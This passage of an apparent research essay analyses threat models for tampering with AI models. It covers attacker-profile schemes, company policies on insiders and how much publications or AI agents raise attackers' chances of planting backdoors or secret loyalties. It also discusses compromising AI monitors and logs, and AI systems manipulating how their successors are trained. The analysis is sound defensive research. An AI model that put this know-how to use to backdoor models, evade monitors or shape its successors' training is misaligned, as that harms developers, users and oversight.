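Other attributes fit tampering less well because Zhang designed them for weapons and hacking. Prior domain knowledge, for example, means expertise in biology, chemistry, radiological or nuclear science, or offensive hacking. A literal reading could put the engineer at P1, even though they know everything the attack requires. A rater who treated model training as the relevant domain might choose P4.

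The evidence behind the tiers also comes from attacks other than model tampering. Zhang based the money tiers mainly on the cost of terrorist operations, including a study of 40 plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost no more than $50,000. The time tiers draw on how long American terrorists spent planning and how long hackers stayed in a network before anyone noticed. Neither is a good basis for rating someone who posts poisoned text in an afternoon and then waits a year for a developer to train on it. That attacker could be at T1 or T5, depending on whether the year of waiting counts.

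The missing access attribute is a more serious problem. A doctoral student who fine-tunes models on a university's computers could have the same profile as the engineer (S4, C1, I2, F1 and T4), because I2 covers both university laboratories and insider positions at companies. The student can build a misaligned model for research but has no way to get it to the public. The engineer's altered data goes into a model that millions of people may use.

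The profile also wouldn't show whether a defence had worked. If the company withdrew the engineer's permission to edit training data, the attack would become much harder, but the engineer would still be at I2 because they would still have access to the company's private code and computers.

Zhang's infrastructure tiers distinguish attackers whose access somebody else can withdraw (I2) from attackers who control the resources themselves (I3). An access attribute could draw a similar distinction by recording what an attacker can change, who has to approve the change, and who will use the resulting model. It would separate the student from the engineer, and the engineer from an executive who can approve changes alone.

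Raters might still disagree, as two of Zhang's examples show. One is a radicalised microbiologist with little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots. Zhang puts this person at S2, but S2 requires someone to run their own models, so S1 would fit better. The other is a criminal group that rents its infrastructure. Zhang puts it at I3, the tier for people who own and operate theirs. These may be slips, but they suggest that the tiers need clearer instructions before different companies use them.

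### STIX labels

Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a standard format that security teams use to share information about threats. It has 12 labels for an attacker's type, such as "criminal" or "terrorist", seven for role, and seven for sophistication, from "none" to "strategic". Zhang borrowed the idea of escalating sophistication from STIX but regards its labels as a tool for organizing information rather than calibrating tests.

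STIX's role labels would be useful for tampering because several parties may take part in one attack. If an intelligence service pays an engineer to poison a model, STIX can label the service a "sponsor" and the engineer an "agent". Zhang's scheme has no such labels, so a rater would have to choose whether to describe the engineer, who has no budget, or the state, which has a very large one.

### Which attackers do company policies name?

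Zhang also searched the safety policies of 12 AI developers for descriptions of who might misuse their models. Eight developers described who might attempt chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, and seven described who might attempt cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI described neither.

The descriptions varied widely in detail. The AI company Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. Microsoft used terms such as "low-skilled actor", and OpenAI in one place referred only to "terrorists". Zhang points out that a tester can't realistically represent a "well-resourced" attacker without knowing how many resources the attacker has.

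Google DeepMind was the only company whose quoted descriptions used RAND's levels. According to its policy, the people most likely to gain from a model's help with such weapons were unlikely to pose an OC3-level threat of stealing its weights. So even this policy used OC3 to describe attackers who might steal a model, not tamper with it. Zhang looked only at weapons and cyberattacks, so the survey doesn't show whether companies name anyone who might tamper with their models.

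Some current policies describe threats that fit tampering better. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that companies whose AI can automate or greatly accelerate research account for the possibility that insiders will modify models without permission, and restrict staff "up to and including the company's CEO". The policy also warns that AI systems used inside a company might manipulate how their successors are trained. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. Its own plans include keeping central logs of AI development and checking them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems.

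This is a change from May 2025, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated or state-controlled insiders from the attackers its main security standard had to stop, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers both theft and "unauthorized modification" of model weights. This version came out four days before Zhang's cut-off date, but Zhang's survey quotes the previous one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, reports that the update introduced a security standard, Security Level 2+. This standard extends RAND's SL2 to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

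OpenAI promises to maintain the integrity of its critical assets, which include model weights and training data. The passage containing this promise mentions risks from networks, devices and personnel but doesn't describe an attacker. The company's policies may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its separate Preparedness Framework.

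These policies focus on people and AI systems that could alter a model from inside a company or after a break-in. Their passages on unauthorised changes don't mention outsiders who plant text on public web pages, even though these attackers don't need the company's permission to change anything.

### One scale or a profile?

A single scale is easier to use in a policy. Anthropic can recommend security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and other companies can look up what that involves. A board can also compare this year's level with last year's without learning six sets of tiers.

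Security Level 2+ shows the limits of such a scale. Google DeepMind apparently wanted some of the protection against insiders that RAND introduces at SL3, but not the whole level, so it created one in between. Anthropic made the opposite adjustment in 2025, when it left certain insiders out of its standard. Insiders fit RAND's scale least well, and both companies had to make an exception for them.

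Profiles can show such differences, but they create far more categories. Zhang's six attributes allow 12,500 combinations (five attributes have five tiers and one has four), compared with RAND's five levels. Most pairs of profiles also have no obvious order, because one profile clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one.

Zhang's two examples fail that test. The microbiologist has more domain knowledge and time, while the criminal group ranks higher on the other four attributes. The tier numbers add up to 13 for the microbiologist and 15 for the group, but adding them assumes that one tier of money matters as much as one tier of knowledge, which is unlikely to be true for every attack.

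Zhang replies that companies already make assumptions about attackers, so a shared list of attributes would at least make those assumptions visible. Zhang proposes that companies publish profiles in their safety policies, explain how each test matches them, and let an outside body check. As a warning, Zhang cites research on six agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance records. The correlations between their ratings ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in which attributes they chose accounted for 38% of the disagreement. The example also suggests a limit to the proposal, since most of the disagreement had other causes that a shared list wouldn't remove.

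A developer can avoid much of the ranking problem by ranking attackers separately for each defence. To decide who should be able to edit post-training data, it can rank them by how much they could change without anyone else's approval. The engineer would come near the top, above a foreign intelligence service that hasn't yet broken in. To decide how much to spend on network security, it can use RAND's levels, where the intelligence service comes first.

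## How far do publication and AI assistance raise weaker attackers?

Any ranking of attackers can go out of date when someone publishes a new method or releases a more capable AI model. How much this helps weak attackers depends on what was limiting them. For many, the main obstacle is getting an altered model to a victim, and a paper on how to alter models does little to help with delivery.

### Uplift as a difference

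Uplift is the difference between two chances of success. If p₁ is an attacker's chance with a publication and p₀ is the chance without it, then:

uplift = p₁ − p₀

Suppose a paper describes a reliable way to train a backdoor into a model. The attacker first has to make the backdoor, then deliver it to victims and benefit from it. The figures below are invented, and the paper changes only the first step:

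| Attacker | Makes the backdoor without the paper | Makes it with the paper | Delivers it and benefits | Succeeds without the paper | Succeeds with the paper | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with an open-weight model | 10% | 90% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 points |
| Research engineer at a developer | 70% | 95% | 40% | 28% | 38% | 10 points |
| State service | 95% | 97% | 30% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 0.6 points |

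The paper almost removes the hobbyist's skill barrier, but the hobbyist's attack still fails more than 99% of the time because few strangers choose the altered model. The state service gains about as little because it could already make the backdoor. The engineer gains most because they have a way to deliver the backdoor but would have some trouble making it without the paper.

The same figures can seem alarming or reassuring. The paper makes the hobbyist nine times as likely to succeed and the engineer only about 1.4 times as likely, yet it raises the engineer's chance by far more percentage points. But there are many more hobbyists than engineers. If 1,000 hobbyists try, the paper adds eight successful attacks on average, though each might reach only a few users.

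A paper can also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Suppose it raises the number of hobbyists who make an attempt from 100 to 1,000, and each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.9%. The expected number of successes then rises from 0.1 to 9. Most of that increase comes from the additional attempts, which uplift per attempt does not count.

An attacker's chance of success "without the paper" should account for everything else the attacker could read. Zhang warns that evaluators who assume different attackers are each "measuring a delta against a different zero". The baseline matters for publication because ten papers could together raise a beginner's chance of making a backdoor from 10% to 90%, even if each research team could truthfully say that its own paper added little to the previous ones.

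### What a reader can reuse

In a 2026 RAND study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe several properties of secret techniques that help explain why some are worth more to an attacker than others. One is size, since a training trick may take a few sentences to explain, while a custom training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code. Another is transferability, meaning how easily the technique carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. A third is shelf life, which depends on how soon something better replaces the technique and how soon somebody else discovers it independently.

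The study covers secrets and excludes general knowledge that is already public, so applying it to published tampering methods is an inference. The inference seems reasonable, since a technique is no less useful to someone who obtained it legally.

The main idea of emergent misalignment, that training on narrow bad examples can cause broad misbehaviour, fits in one sentence, so a team that published it but withheld its training details would still have given the idea away. When the bad examples are insecure code, though, the effect doesn't transfer reliably from one model to another. Souly and colleagues' result on the number of poisoned documents held for every model size they tried, but only for simple backdoors.

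A tampering method is also useful only until developers learn to block it. If another team would have found the same method six months later, publishing it gives attackers a six-month head start, which is temporary but could still matter.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. By the same reasoning, a paper on poisoning post-training data is of little direct use to someone without access to such data. A thief who can't use a stolen recipe might sell it to someone who can. Nobody needs to buy a public paper, but a person who has learned to apply it could sell that skill to someone with access.

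Individuals may gain most from methods used after pre-training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that fine-tuning and similar techniques are cheap and fairly simple, so small teams or even individuals could use them to make public models more capable. Many tampering methods also rely on fine-tuning, so they are cheap too.

### An idea, a recipe or a finished model

Researchers can release anything from a general idea to a model that already misbehaves. The placements in this table are judgements:

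| Release | Requirements it eases | Who gains most | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea | Skill, slightly | An engineer who can design experiments | Settings that work |
| Full training details | Skill, and resources through fewer failed runs | An engineer with few chances to experiment | Access to a model that people use |
| Training data | Skill and resources | A contractor who can supply data but can't design it | Confidence that it will work on the target model |
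| Code | Skill | A hobbyist with hardware but little experience | Users |
| Finished weights | Access to an altered model, skill and resources | A hobbyist who wants something to upload | Users, or a way into a developer's own model |

Finished weights save the most work but are useful for the narrowest range of attacks. The engineer wants to change the employer's next model and has no use for a different one that someone else has altered. A recipe takes more work but can be reused. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw the same contrast between stealing weights and stealing insights. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the technique before publication could have improved every language model it went on to train, though it wouldn't have gained a finished model.

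Releasing poisoned data or a model organism can also help defenders recognise copies of it. A developer can search its training set for the published data, and a registry can use a checksum to spot an exact copy of the model. Neither check would find new data or a new model made from the same recipe.

The risk of publication also depends on the behaviour trained into the model. If researchers train a model to favour an invented company, releasing its weights carries little risk because a criminal could not profit from it. Publishing the training method could be more dangerous if an attacker could use it to train a model that favours a real company.

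None of these releases helps attackers much with delivery. A few papers may help them benefit from an attack by choosing a behaviour that is valuable to an attacker, as *SilentCall* did with the theft of login credentials.

### Sharing the models or keeping the recipe secret

Kwon and colleagues want researchers to share model organisms of secret loyalty under disclosure standards, while one member of the team would publish the test results but not the recipe for building the models. That member wanted to build them so that defences would be mature before real attacks appear, and knew of no better way to achieve this than testing the defences on artificial cases.

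Sharing the weights but keeping the recipe secret gives a hobbyist a ready-made model and gives the engineer very little. The engineer gains more if researchers publish the recipe and keep the weights. A team worried about insiders should therefore guard the recipe more carefully, while a team worried about registries should pay more attention to the weights. Lending the models to vetted auditors would limit both risks but exclude researchers without the right connections.

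Secrecy also makes the science harder to check, especially if results depend on the recipe as much as Szablewski and colleagues found. Zhang describes the same problem in safety evaluations, where withholding details may stop dangerous information from spreading but prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the work.

A team can delay publishing an attack method but can't undo publication, which is a reason to wait when the danger is unclear. But waiting can hurt defenders more than attackers if a capable attacker has already worked out the method in private.

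Withholding another recipe for simple backdoors or emergent misalignment would probably achieve little, since several are already public and delivery remains the main obstacle. The case for withholding the first reliable recipe for a broad secret loyalty would be stronger, because some insiders already have the access to use one.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

In a May 2026 post, Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by itself in training, because unintended misalignment has no procedure for defenders to copy. Defenders who know an attacker's procedure, and have at least as much skill and computing power as the attacker, can run it themselves and look for the traces it leaves.

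He sees other advantages too. An attacker who has compromised one company's model probably hasn't compromised its rivals', so models from several companies can check each other's work. A company can also lock out the person responsible once it catches them, whereas finding one misaligned model does nothing to prevent another.

The argument about copying the procedure supports publication, because defenders can't rehearse a method nobody has described to them. But Banerjee calls it a weak claim, since it says only that a way to create a loyalty might come with a way to detect one. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, because knowing how the attack worked didn't help the filter in *Phantom Transfer*. The traces defenders learn to recognise from one method may also be absent when an attacker uses another.

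Banerjee also suggests monitoring people instead of very capable AI systems. He expects attackers to use a company's own AI research systems to do the technical work. A person would still have to tell the AI what to do, and the company could find those instructions in its logs.

This defence is weakest against the company leaders who worry him most. Logs will catch an executive only if the executive can't switch them off or edit them and somebody is willing to act on what they contain. Kwon and colleagues add that an attacker with access to the training systems could also compromise an AI monitor. A company's logs also wouldn't cover a hobbyist who runs an open-weight model at home.

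Banerjee accepts that "easier" doesn't mean easy. Nobody has solved misalignment, so a problem could be considerably easier and still be very hard.

### Can agents replace people and months?

RAND's OC levels depend partly on an operation's staff and time, but an attacker with capable AI agents might do the same work with fewer people in less time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users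 (25%).

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development. The work can also be expensive. The heaviest users among researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. At that rate, an OC2 budget of $10,000 would last less than half a day and an OC3 budget of $1 million about six weeks, but a simple backdoor in a small model would take far less work.

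A long attack also gives an agent many chances to fail. Suppose an attack consists of five tasks of four to eight hours each, and an agent has an independent 35% chance of completing each one unaided. Its chance of completing all five is about 0.5% (0.35⁵). If the attacker can run each task three times and pick out a good result, the chance of success rises to 73% per task and about 20% for all five. But recognising a good result takes some of the skill that the agent was supposed to replace.

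OpenAI's figures cover work its researchers gave to agents, so they don't directly measure what a beginner could do or how well agents tamper with models. Commercial models may also refuse to help. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, but Zhang cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that these trail the best closed models by six months to a year, so refusals would only delay attackers.

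### What the hacking evidence adds

AI has also become much better at the skills RAND's scale was designed around. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws in software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April, was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

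The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, so the rise might reflect more searching rather than a better model. In curl, which is heavily tested software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

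Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. This is the most relevant claim for RAND's scale, which limits OC2 operations to several weeks. If attackers could work that fast, an operation could stay within that limit while doing work that used to take an OC4 team much longer.

Such speed may still depend on having experts in charge. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users needed skilled people to direct the models and check their results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Quinn noted that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended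 systems. OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face in July, so agents can get into at least some real companies.

RAND's definitions can still be used despite these advances, because each level covers operations roughly "comparable to" a team of a certain size. If one person's agents can do the work of ten experienced hackers for several months, the operation belongs in OC3, even though counting the people involved would put it lower. Money may become a better guide than staff numbers, since an attacker can pay for more agents without recruiting anyone.

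Publication and AI assistance change who can reach each level. If many individuals can run OC3 operations, a company that wants protection from individuals needs defences that used to be necessary only against crime groups and insiders. RAND's 2024 scores may also need updating, although defenders can use agents too and the average company's security may improve.

Zhang's profiles can describe the change more directly because they record people, money and time separately. A tester could keep an attacker at one person and $1,000, add an AI agent, and see how much less time the attack takes. The tester should also record what the person already knew, because an expert may use an AI model to save time, while a beginner may depend on it for knowledge.

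### What agents cannot supply

An AI agent can write training code, but it can't give an outsider an employee's permission to edit post-training data. It might help the outsider steal a password, but then the attack is a break-in and the company's network security matters again. It also can't make a developer collect a particular web page, or train and release its next model sooner.

Agents could help more with building a reputation, for example by maintaining useful software projects for months before an attack. Users would still have to choose the altered model. Software also can't replace a state's legal powers or its officers who can enter a building.

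AI assistance may therefore help well-placed people more than it helps weak outsiders. An executive who wants a secretly loyal model could have an AI agent do the training instead of engineers who might refuse or tell someone, especially if the agent lacks the usual safeguards. The executive ranks as an OC3 insider either way, even though using the agent makes the attack much easier to keep secret.

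Banerjee expects that installing a secret loyalty will be too difficult for one researcher without substantial help from AI, and he thinks attackers will probably wait until AI can automate AI research. Researchers have already trained narrow loyalties into models with ordinary fine-tuning, so his prediction is more plausible for broad ones.

### Has anyone measured uplift for tampering?

No published study appears to have measured how much a paper or an AI agent improves a person's chance of tampering with a model. Researchers have measured uplift in other fields by giving one group a tool and comparing it with a group that doesn't have the tool. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which beginners with AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as beginners with only internet search. That ratio alone doesn't give the size of the uplift, since rises from 5%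 to 20% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold.

The closest work on tampering is *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used an AI agent to automate backdooring a small open-weight model. The process took about 21 minutes and cost less than a dollar. The study compared the system with other attack methods, but did not compare people who had the system with people who didn't. The low cost suggests that resources aren't much of a barrier, but the experts who built the system had already supplied much of the skill.

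A trial could measure fairly safely how much publications and AI assistance help weaker attackers. Researchers could ask volunteers to train a harmless hidden behaviour into a small model on an isolated computer, then test whether it works and whether an auditor can find it. Some volunteers would have only general textbooks, while others would also have a paper, its code or an AI agent. Including both beginners and experienced engineers would show who gains most from each type of help. Delivery would need a separate study, because volunteers can't ethically try to get an altered model to strangers.
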